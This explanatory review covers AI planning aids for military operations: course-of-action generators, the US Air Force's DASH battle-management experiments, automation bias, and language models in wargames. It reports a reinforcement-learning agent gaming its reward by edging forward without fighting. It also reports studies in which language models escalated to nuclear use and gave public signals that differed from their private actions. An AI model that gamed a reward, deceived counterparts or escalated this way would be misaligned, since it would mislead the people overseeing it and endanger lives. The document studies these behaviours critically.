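For ten platoons, the search examined about 4,500 arrangements and took an average of under eight minutes on twelve processor cores. It ranked them with a formula that, apart from constants, comes to:

value = 1.1 × enemy strength remaining − 0.2 × own strength remaining

Lower values are better. Dividing 1.1 by 0.2 gives 5.5, so removing one more unit of the enemy's strength offsets the loss of 5.5 units of one's own. Schubert and colleagues chose these weights to put stopping the enemy first. A commander might give much more weight to soldiers' lives, and would need a way to change the 0.2 for the ranking to be useful.

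Schubert and colleagues recognise that a decision-maker shown only the top plan can just accept or reject it, and may at worst ignore the system altogether. Like Roth and Schulte, they also want to avoid a list of near-identical plans, so their software groups plans with similar placements and similar values, then shows the best of each group. With seven platoons, it found 51 groups, only two of which contained a winning plan. A commander can learn from this that victory depends on one of two fairly specific ideas.

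Grouping the plans gives the operator a better choice, but Schubert and colleagues leave the interaction between system and decision-maker as an open question and report no test with users.

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose automating the whole planning process. Language models would read the orders from higher headquarters, other models would build a picture of the enemy from sensors and doctrine, and a simulation would play several friendly plans against the enemy's most likely one. The system would compare the plans by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. Different plans may score best on different measures, so somebody has to decide how much extra damage to accept for a better chance of success.

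Park and colleagues want the system to explain each result, including the phase of the operation in which a plan gains or loses its advantage and what might need adjusting. That information could be very useful to a commander. So far, the system is only a design and has not been tested with users.

### Written feedback, sketches and a squad that didn't fight

Language models make it easier for operators to respond to a proposed plan. *COA-GPT* (2024) describes a US Army system that generates a course of action, shows it as a graphic with a short summary, and revises it after written feedback. Once the evaluator approves the plan, the system simulates it several times. To keep the comparison fair, the developers gave the same two pieces of feedback on every plan that included human input. This tests whether the system can carry out a correction, but not whether an operator can notice what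 needs correcting.

COA-GPT was part of the Army's largest experiment in July 2026. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders could also direct the software by drawing on a shared map. The program's manager said that communicating intent to machines across a distributed team was a major scientific hurdle. The announcement gives no results.

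*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype for leaders of much smaller units. The leader draws a route in the mapping software the Army already uses, and the prototype plays it out in a three-dimensional simulation of the terrain. This worked for a single squad. The simulated soldiers can't scout ahead or take cover in buildings, but Corbett expects even this simple version to help leaders estimate movement times and the distances at which fighting would begin.

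Corbett also tried to have the software find its own plans through reinforcement learning, where the software practises in the simulation and learns to collect as many points as possible. The task was to destroy an enemy squad. Each of the five variants trained in less than four hours, within Corbett's six-hour limit, but none learned to do the task successfully.

The scoring system may explain this. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points plus 0.45 for each of about ten soldiers, or roughly 9.5 in total. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points. If the squad made one decision per step, it could earn up to 10 points by edging forward for all 5,000 steps. In three of the five variants, the software averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points without killing or losing anyone, so nearly all of those points must have come from moving closer.

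Corbett attributes the failure to training that settled too early on a mediocre solution. That may be true, but the scoring rewarded the mediocre solution. A person watching the playback would see the problem at once, whereas a graph of rising scores would look like success.

As a remedy, Corbett proposes starting the learning from the leader's own plan, so that the software would build its proposal on the operator's. Corbett has not tested this yet, and a user study is still to come.

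The systems differ widely in how far anyone has tested them with people:

| System | What the operator can enter | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| CADET (Kott and colleagues) | Outline plan, expected enemy actions, edits | Blind grading by nine officers; two teams of eight |
| Course of Action Recommender (Schwartz and colleagues) | Own plan, enemy plan, objectives, priorities | Interviews with six experts; trust tests planned |
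| SWAP (Seehuus and colleagues) | Own plan, adjusted routes | 52 cadets; feedback reported, hypothesis tests not |
| Swedish planner (Schubert and colleagues) | Left open | None reported |
| Automated architecture (Park and colleagues) | Orders from headquarters | None; a proposal |
| COA-GPT (*COA-GPT*) | Written feedback, later also sketches | Standard feedback in 2024; Army experiment in 2026, no results given |
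| AGAMOTTO (Corbett) | Own plan, expected enemy position | Planned |

None of these tests compared operators who could correct the software's assumptions with operators who could only accept or reject its plans.

### What a simulated chance of success means

A simulated success rate of 80 per cent means that the plan succeeded in 80 per cent of the simulated battles. The plan's real chance of success may be very different if the model of combat or the assumption about the enemy is wrong.

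In an invented example, a battalion has to cross a river. Plan A uses one bridge, and plan B splits the force between two. The enemy has a reserve that can stay where it is or move towards the river.

| | Reserve stays | Reserve moves |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A succeeds | 80% | 30% |
| Plan B succeeds | 60% | 55% |

The software ranks plan A first by 20 points when the staff assumes that the reserve will stay. Changing only that assumption puts plan B first by 25 points. The software's calculations are correct in both cases.

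The staff might think that the reserve will probably stay but be unsure. If *q* is the probability that it stays, the two plans are equally good when:

0.80*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*) = 0.60*q* + 0.55(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 5/9, or about 56 per cent. An intelligence officer who is 90 per cent sure that the reserve will stay can recommend plan A. One who is 60 per cent sure faces a very close decision and should probably look for more information before trusting the ranking.

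The table also shows that the enemy does better by moving the reserve whichever plan the battalion chooses, which testing against a single enemy plan would not reveal. A capable opponent will therefore move it if free to, so plan B is the better choice unless something prevents the move. Staffs that test their plans only against the enemy's "most likely" action need to ask why the enemy would choose it.

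In the Swedish system, enemy platoons keep to fixed routes however the battle develops, so the search can find an arrangement that works very well against those routes but badly against an enemy who leaves them. With the Army's recommender, a staff could at least run a what-if query about the opponent by entering a second enemy plan and repeating the search.

The number of runs matters as well, when the simulation includes chance. For a success rate *p* measured over *n* runs, the 95 per cent margin of error is about:

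1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Plan A's 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way with 100 runs, and less than 1 point with 10,000. But if every run assumes that the reserve stays, even 10,000 runs provide no information about the 30 per cent in the next column.

Searching through many plans adds its own bias. Suppose the software tests 100 plans that would each succeed exactly 60 per cent of the time, and simulates each plan 100 times. The top plan will typically score about 72 per cent by luck. If the software shows that figure to a commander, it overstates the plan's chances by 12 percentage points. Simulating the top plan again with new random numbers corrects this error and takes little computation.

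Rerunning a simulation with new random numbers doesn't correct errors in the combat model, and a search tends to find plans that benefit from those errors. The Swedish system calculates losses from US Army tables and ignores terrain and weather during the fighting. If one plan depends on defending a steep ridge and another on defending an open field, the software doesn't count the ridge's defensive advantage. The error therefore affects the ranking of the plans as well as their scores.

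The calibration of these estimates is also hard to check, because nobody can fight the same battle a hundred times. Kott and colleagues adjusted CADET's loss estimates to match those of military professionals. That probably removes absurd results, but it also builds in any mistakes the professionals share, and an operator with the same training is unlikely to notice them.

Some military writers reject the use of wargames as forecasts. The French joint forces' *Wargaming Handbook*, published by CICDE, says that wargaming "does not serve predictive purposes" and describes it as a way to examine players' actions and their consequences. *Forging Wargamers* criticizes many senior leaders for expecting an "electronic oracle" to evaluate their plans quickly. It argues that a wargame loses its value if people don't understand the events that led the computer to pass or fail a plan.

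This objection goes a little too far for simulations that compare plans. A staff that can test 50 variations overnight may find a timing problem it would have missed by hand, even if the percentages are unreliable. But the objection is right about what the operator needs to see, which for the river crossing is that plan A depends on the reserve staying put. A staff that knows this can send someone to watch the reserve and switch to plan B if it moves.

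## The US Air Force's battle-management experiments of 2025 and 2026

Air battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, from a radar aircraft or a control centre on the ground. They often have only minutes to deal with a new threat, and several tasks can arrive at once. In 2025, the US Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas to see whether software could help battle managers decide faster. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force built software for one kind of decision, and battle managers used it in simulated combat.

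The decisions come from an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 separate choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The Air Force has announced its results in press releases and interviews. These don't explain who judged whether an option would work, or whether the judges knew which options came from software. (The officers who graded CADET's plans did not know.)

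### DASH 1: listing possible actions

The first sprint, in April 2025, covered a function the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". The software identifies which actions are possible, permissible and desirable for something on the battlefield, such as an enemy tank or a friendly aircraft short of fuel. Four company teams and one Air Force team took part, along with US and Canadian battle managers, according to the news site MilitarySpot.

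The battle managers first worked through a combat scenario unaided, then through similar scenarios with the new tools. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* gives the Air Force's initial analysis. With the tools, average decision time fell to one-seventh of the unaided time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. After about a week of coding, its errors were "on par with human error."

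The crews did the unaided run first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The scenarios may also have differed in difficulty, since Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* describes them as similar but not identical. Starting half the crews with the tools, as the Norwegian trial of SWAP did, would have reduced the effect of practice. Neither practice nor a difference in difficulty is likely to explain a seven-fold improvement on its own.

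If the software and people had the same error rate, software that produced three times as many valid solutions as people also produced about three times as many invalid ones.

### DASH 2: ten options in eight seconds

The second sprint, in July 2025, focused on "match effectors", or choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that a task might need one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools that read each task and returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

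The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes final demonstrations that compared people using the tools with people working without them. The software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the unaided teams. Tools from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The official account again describes the software as being as accurate as people.

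Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the experiments, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's options were completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blames the two-week limit, which left too little time to build in checks.

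Even if software makes mistakes no more often than people do, it can still produce many that an operator has to catch. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. The higher figure is a projection, since the tool ran without the fix.

The published speed figures are hard to reconcile. Ohlund said that the software made recommendations 16 times faster. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement, and Breaking Defense gets 400-fold by also counting the larger number of options. A participating airman recalled that the task took about ten minutes without the software. These figures presumably measure different things. The time that matters to a battle manager runs from receiving a task to making a decision, including the time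 spent reading the options.

### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

The third sprint, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. For example, a bomber might be able to approach a target from several directions, each carrying different risks and needing different support, such as refuelling, jamming or cyberattacks. Six companies and an Air Force team again supplied the tools, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians.

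Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the options people produced. The software could generate a course of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

Ohlund explained several limits of this comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. It sets the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, against the people as a whole, at 48 per cent. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best crew. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores usually overstates how good it is a little, although luck alone can't plausibly account for a gap of 49 percentage points.

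The organisers also chose problems outside the participants' usual training. Most had experience of air operations, but some scenarios involved a strange electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy ship adrift. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately kept them under stress.

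The crews and the software received the same briefing, about 20 pages containing the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapons data. The crews often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the winning company had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Part of the difference may therefore come from how easily each side could access the data, and a searchable briefing might have raised the crews' score without machine-made plans.

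The DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully represent weather, which had caused the bad option in Claude's example from DASH 2. Staff introduced weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. It isn't clear how much these announcements affected the score of 97 per cent.

A closed airfield is also the kind of fact the captain in the opening example needed to tell the software. The announcements could have tested whether a crew could give the software such a fact and get a better plan, but the published accounts don't report whether any crew tried.

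Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) from the software. But Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

Because of these limits, the result of 97 against 48 is a poor estimate of how experienced planners would compare with software on familiar work. It is more relevant to crews facing unfamiliar problems under pressure, as they will in real battles.

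### MASH and the sprint of July 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the functions from the first three sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. Six companies and an Air Force team built the tools. One tool listed possible actions against a target, another ranked the means of carrying them out, and a third added the support each pairing of action and means would need. The three tools could come from different companies because an Air Force Research Laboratory program passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

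Members of the Space Force took part as operators for the first time. Henley writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators also looked for flaws in the software's decision logic and reported these to programmers seated directly behind them.

The best-known figure from MASH comes from one officer, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that with the tool his team completed five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one a week earlier. During that week the team had also gained practice, and the programmers had been improving their software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled those of the previous sprints.

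Joining tools together also lets their errors build up. Suppose each tool is right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and a mistake at any step ruins the plan. The chance of a sound plan after *n* steps is then:

P(sound plan) = 0.97^*n*

This gives about 91 per cent for three steps and 67 per cent for 13. A battle manager who checks the results after each step can stop a mistake before it affects later steps, but one who sees only the finished plans has to notice, for example, that a well-supported attack began with the wrong choice of action.

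The next DASH took place in July 2026. A Space Force officer led the crew, which completed baseline runs and runs with the companies' software. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the fight. Software measured how the crew carried out the process in each run, so operators and programmers could immediately see a tool's effect. According to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), specialists were also analysing the operators' workload. Neither account gives results for speed, quality or workload, and the Air Force does not appear to have published any later figures as of early December 2026.

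Ohlund says that this experiment focused on game theory and that future ones will too. The aim is to give operators ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where they must weigh one advantage against another. The share of viable plans will be a less useful score for such problems, because two plans can both be viable while one risks an aircraft and the other lets a target escape. Choosing between them depends on the commander's priorities.

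### Whose decisions the figures describe

The Air Force has published several measures of speed and quality, but most of the quality figures describe the software alone, not the decisions crews made with it.

| Experiment | Speed or output | Quality | Whose quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Crews with tools decided seven times faster | Errors on a par with people's | Software |
| DASH 2 | Recommendations 16 times faster; 30 times as many options | Errors on a par with people's; one tool about 70% valid | Software |
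| DASH 3 | Under 1 minute against about 19 | 97% against 48% viable | Best tool, and people alone |
| MASH | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | Improved in the second week; no figure | Plans submitted during the sprint |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figures | No figures | |

The remark about MASH comes closest to a result for operators and software working together. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that the volume and quality of submitted courses of action rose remarkably in the second week. But the crews were gaining experience while the programmers were changing the software, so even an exact figure wouldn't show how much the exchange between operator and software contributed.

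The missing joint score matters because a crew using the best tool might not achieve 97 per cent. If the crew accepted every option unchanged, 97 per cent of its plans would be viable. A higher score would mean that the crew was catching or repairing some of the bad options, and a lower score would mean that its choices and edits were doing harm overall. Such harm is possible when fewer than half of the plans people make for themselves are viable.

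The Air Force may already have the data. It designed DASH 2 to compare people working alone with people using the tools, and its human performance specialists collected data on the operators' performance and workload.

### Building on an 80 per cent solution

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions". Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more after finding that they provided a good starting point.

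This is compatible with the best tool's score of 97 per cent, since a viable plan can still need improvement and Nguyen may have been describing other tools as well. But an operator can't safely assume that an 80 per cent solution leaves only a fifth of the work. The operator can see a blank where the refuelling aircraft should go, but has to check the whole plan to find a mistake in a completed line, such as a weapon whose sensor doesn't work through cloud.

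Operators have plenty of time for such checks. People working alone needed 19 minutes. If the software takes one minute and the operator spends five minutes repairing the plan, they finish in six. Even with ten minutes of repairs, they finish eight minutes sooner than people working alone.

Changing one part of a plan can also disrupt another. For example, an operator who delays a strike by half an hour to wait for clearer skies may leave the bombers without a tanker. Ideally, the software would recheck the fuel and timing after each edit and propose a repair, so that the operator wouldn't have to correct the plan by hand. The Air Force has published nothing on whether the DASH 3 tools could do this.

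Building on a draft could also cause the problem that Layton and colleagues saw in pilots who received complete routes. An operator given a finished attack plan may improve its details without asking whether to attack at all.

### In the loop and on the loop

Ohlund distinguishes two roles for the operator in AFCEA's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. A human in the loop helps create the decision, while a human on the loop makes the final decisions from recommendations that the computer has already triaged, prioritised and sequenced. Other writers often use "on the loop" for a person who supervises a system that acts by itself and who can stop it. In Ohlund's usage, the person still takes the action, after the software has done most of the thinking.

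Nguyen was in the loop when building on the software's draft. Battle managers don't have the authority to order a space or cyber operation, so they prepare options for a general who does. For MASH, Ohlund wants computers to go through every possible combination and produce a high-quality "menu of decisions". The general would then be on the loop rather than in it, and so would the battle managers if they just passed the menu along.

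The faster workflow favours the second role. An operator who adds a fact or questions an assumption slows every task, while the software is faster because it works without such interruptions. If the Air Force judges tools by the speed and number of their recommendations, companies have little reason to build in a pause for the operator's contribution. Scoring the quality of the final decision as well would give companies a reason to include that pause.

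Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then commander of the squadron that hosted the experiments, told AFCEA that a human will always make the final decision. That promise is kept whether a general picks the first option on a list or a crew spends ten minutes helping to write the plan.

The sprints included a lot of two-way communication, much of it between operators and programmers. During DASH 2, programmers often sat beside the battle managers and used their criticism to improve the tools. Some companies ran through the simulation while airmen supplied extra context. An operator in a real battle won't have a programmer beside them, so the software itself would need a way to take in that context.

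### Checking thousands of options

The 6,000 solutions from DASH 2 come to about 300 per problem. A crew with 20 problems to solve in an hour has three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per option if it reads them all. Even at the old pace of 16 minutes per problem, a crew would have only about three seconds for each of 300 options, compared with about a minute and a half for each of ten.

Improving the software reduces the number of bad options without making it practical to check them all:

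| Share of options that are valid | Invalid options among 300 | Invalid options among 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 1,800 |
| 90% | 30 | 600 |
| 97% | 9 | 180 |

The software ranks the options, and the operator looks at the first few (four worked well in the Air Force's earlier experiment with uncrewed vehicles). The operator therefore depends on the software to put sound options at the top.

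Having several options helps less if they share a mistake. Suppose each of the top three has a 30 per cent chance of being invalid. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are invalid is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If they would all be invalid for the same reason, such as relying on infrared weapons when the software has not accounted for cloud cover, the chance is still 30 per cent.

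Ohlund argues that having many options is useful because a commander can carry out a few and keep others ready in case the situation changes. Having many options can also widen an operator's thinking. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when a task called for sensors, a reconnaissance aircraft came to mind automatically, but a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk.

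Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software is most valuable when it proposes options an operator would never have thought of, but those are also the hardest for the operator to check. The 48 per cent from DASH 3 points to the same difficulty. Spotting a flaw in a plan may be easier than writing a sound one, but people who struggled to solve these problems themselves are unlikely to catch every subtle error in the software's answers.

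Software could do some of the checking with simple rules that reject any plan that runs out of fuel or uses an infrared weapon under cloud, provided someone has thought to write them and the system has the weather data. For problems that nobody anticipated, operator input would be far more efficient than reading through the options. A battle manager who noticed the cloud could enter one constraint to remove every infrared option from the list of 300, then review the new top options. This is a strong reason to expect two-way communication to become more useful as software produces more options, but the published DASH results don't show whether it does.

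### The case for wider use

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the US military should use decision-support software for much more than choosing targets. They cite an Army corps that used a system called Maven to do targeting work with 20 people in 2022. Similar work took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two cases are 19 years apart, so software may not account for the whole difference.

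One proposal concerns the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes, which runs from a commander's guidance to the day of the missions. Staffs choose targets, match weapons to them, assign aircraft and crews, and write detailed orders. They do much of this work in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters can end up with different versions. If one copy is out of date, a staff may attack a site that another staff has already moved to the no-strike list. Replacing the copies with a single shared record could prevent this.

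Using software to assign aircraft would save the most time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that the task might take a few hours, including review, instead of 12 to 18. They compare it to scheduling parcel deliveries, though they acknowledge that delivery companies don't operate under fire. Software could also make it easier to add an urgent target late in the cycle by working out the consequences for every other mission.

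They are more cautious about matching weapons to targets and planning individual missions, which they say software is unlikely to do reliably without experienced people. DASH 2 tried to speed up much the same weapon-matching task. Claude's infrared example supports their caution, although software developed in only two weeks is weak evidence of what a finished system could do.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the main obstacle is data. In their example, software finds two available F-35s that can carry the right missiles and two available pilots. It can't check whether the pilots are qualified to use those missiles, because only their squadron has the records, so today a planner phones the squadron to ask. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to connect the records to the software. For routine facts, that is better than relying on an operator to notice and fill each gap. Operators would still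 need a way to enter facts that aren't in any database, such as that a pilot has just fallen ill.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that staffs could use the time saved either to react faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. The risks they list include automation bias, pressure from leaders to cut the time and the number of people involved, and less cross-checking by officers who assume that the software has already done it. They recommend better interfaces and training, and argue that faster processing rarely improves operations much unless the military also changes who validates and oversees the results.

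### Automation bias and the loss of command judgement

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (The Defence Horizon Journal), believe that the damage is more serious than occasional wrong decisions. They start from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea that good commanders have a *coup d'œil*, an ability to grasp a confused situation quickly as a whole. Officers develop this ability partly through practice. If software always produces the first draft, they get less practice and may eventually lack the judgement to recognise a bad draft.

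The risk could grow as the software improves, since an officer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to look for one. Two-week experiments can't measure this effect. The officers in DASH had also learned to plan without these tools, so their performance is weak evidence of how officers who train with them from the start would perform.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also write that people in high-stakes work accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. That range seems too high to apply generally, because Mercado's students and Layton's pilots accepted bad proposals less than half the time. The students accepted them much less often when the display showed the agent's uncertainty. How often people accept bad advice evidently depends a good deal on the display and the task, so designers have some control over it.

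A second concern is that commanders who all use similar software will think alike and miss the same deceptions. The Air Force's design offers some protection because it lets the service replace one company's tool with another. But Ohlund wants the service to select the best tool for each function, and if every headquarters then uses the same one, they will all share its blind spots. However, Mucheberger's experience suggests that software can also broaden the range of options a person considers, at least at first.

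Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's third concern is that software can hide political and ethical choices. For example, a ranking of strike options has to give some weight to civilian risk. If programmers set that weight and a general sees only the resulting list, the general is responsible for a choice the programmers partly made. Showing the weight and letting the general change it would address much of this problem, as long as the general has time to consider it.

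As remedies, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders record the reasoning behind their decisions, that staffs routinely challenge the software's recommendations, and that headquarters keep the ability to work without it. Ordinary units could maintain that ability by regularly repeating the unaided baseline runs from the DASH experiments. Crews would practice planning for themselves, and commanders would find out whether their crews were getting worse at it.

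## Language models as opponents, umpires and advisers in wargames

In an open-ended wargame, players state their moves in words and can try anything they can describe. An umpire decides what happens next, and there is often no score. The combat simulations used to test military plans, by contrast, allow only the actions their programmers included, and their results are numbers such as losses and hours. Language models can read and write moves, so they can serve in an open-ended game as an opponent, an umpire, or an adviser to one of the teams.

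People traditionally serve as the opponents, umpires and advisers in wargames. At the US Naval War College, players write orders for their forces, and umpires acting as subordinate commanders on both sides carry them out. Experts then decide the outcome of any combat. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk explain in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that the pause between turns, usually overnight, gives the umpires time to assess what happened and prepare new information for the players.

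### A turn at the river crossing

Suppose the battalion in the earlier river-crossing example plays out plan B, which splits its force between two bridges. The staff writes that both halves will cross at 2 a.m. and meet on the far side.

A language model plays the enemy, with instructions that describe the enemy's aims and forces. In the simulation, the enemy could only move its reserve or leave it in place, but in the game the model can write that the enemy commander orders a nearby town to evacuate across the southern bridge.

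A second model acts as umpire. It reads both sides' orders and rules that the crowd blocks the southern bridge for three hours, which leaves half the battalion alone on the far bank until five.

A third model advises the staff. Before the move, it could have prompted them to consider what the northern half would do if the southern bridge closed. Now it suggests that the northern half dig in and wait. An officer objects that there is no cover on that bank, so the model proposes bringing everyone else over the northern bridge.

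A language model playing the opponent responds to a plan with an action, whereas a ranking system would give the plan a score. A model acting as umpire is assigned to neither side, though players can dispute its rulings. A model acting as adviser does much the same job as the decision-support systems in the earlier cases, but it can also discuss options nobody had listed.

### What a surprise can bring out

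Because of the evacuation, the staff realizes that it assumed clear roads in both plans. It could have studied the simulated success rates for hours without noticing this assumption.

An officer may know that 6,000 people live in the town but not think to tell the planning software until the enemy's move gives a reason to mention it.

A surprise also makes a team act on its priorities. If half the force is cut off, the staff has to either attack on time with the other half or wait until everyone is across. Its choice shows roughly how much delay it would accept to avoid losses, which officers may find hard to express as a weight between 0 and 1.

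In *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (Turn Zero, 2026), the Australian wargamer James Moorhouse writes that some of the best moments come when the person playing the enemy offers a counter-option and the players argue it through over several rounds. He adds that when someone dismisses an enemy move with "that would never happen", the remark is often one of the more useful results of the day, provided somebody writes it down. These are one practitioner's impressions, but they fit the battalion commander's wish for a "thinking enemy".

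A single game can't show how likely an evacuation is, or which plan would work better on average if one happened. But once the staff have thought of an evacuation, they can add it to a simulation and compare the plans again.

### Escalation in the 2024 studies

A language model that plays the enemy or advises a staff has to behave sensibly in a crisis, but early studies found reasons to doubt that it would. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations in a wargame. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

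*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compares national-security experts with three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Each model simulated teams of players, writing about 1,050 words of discussion between them for each move. The researchers gave the simulated players combinations of age, experience and other traits drawn from the records of the first 107 human players. They also tried variations, such as leaving out the president's orders or telling the simulated players to disagree more.

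According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. Each model wrote all the players' lines, so the experiment tested how well a model imitates a team, not how a real team responds to a model's advice.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play longer games against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side went through three steps:

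1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides committed to their actions at the same time. They chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, so the game was less open than the one at the river. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

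The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages fit 14 appearances per model, so the last column represents one game for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose slightly less extreme actions both times, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war.

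No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time.

The models also changed their behaviour when a scenario had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without one and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight games. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and launched a large nuclear attack on the last. Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. But a staff that tests a model in an exercise without a deadline can't assume that it will be equally cautious when time is short.

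Parts of the set-up encouraged escalation. The briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and at least one scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Players who showed restraint also tended to lose. A model playing to win under these conditions had good reason to be aggressive, and because no people played the same games, it's hard to say whether they would have done much better.

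Compared with the models in Rivera's study, these models gave elaborate reasons for escalating and had recognisable styles. Claude, for example, usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when it took more serious actions, it went further than its signal 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Such an opponent could teach a staff not to rely on an enemy's declared intentions. But an opponent that never concedes could also teach the staff that offers and threats are useless, which would be a bad lesson to take into a real crisis.

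The same games suggest a problem for models used as advisers. Before one of GPT-5.2's surprise attacks, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but then forecast another empty threat. A staff that read only the forecast would have missed the warning, which was more useful.

### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models from American and Chinese developers with separate questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five actions to a nuclear-armed state: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which state the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure. This produced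 9,514 prompts across all the scenarios, and each model answered each prompt five times.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Threats were much more common, and the combined share of threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, which looks like a contradiction. Part of the explanation is that a game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, and the turns were independent, then:

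P(nuclear use during a game) = 1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

That is far above 2 per cent but well below the 64 to 86 per cent in Payne's games. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the scenarios, the model versions and an opponent that was also escalating. A model's answers to single questions are therefore poor predictors of how it will play a whole crisis.

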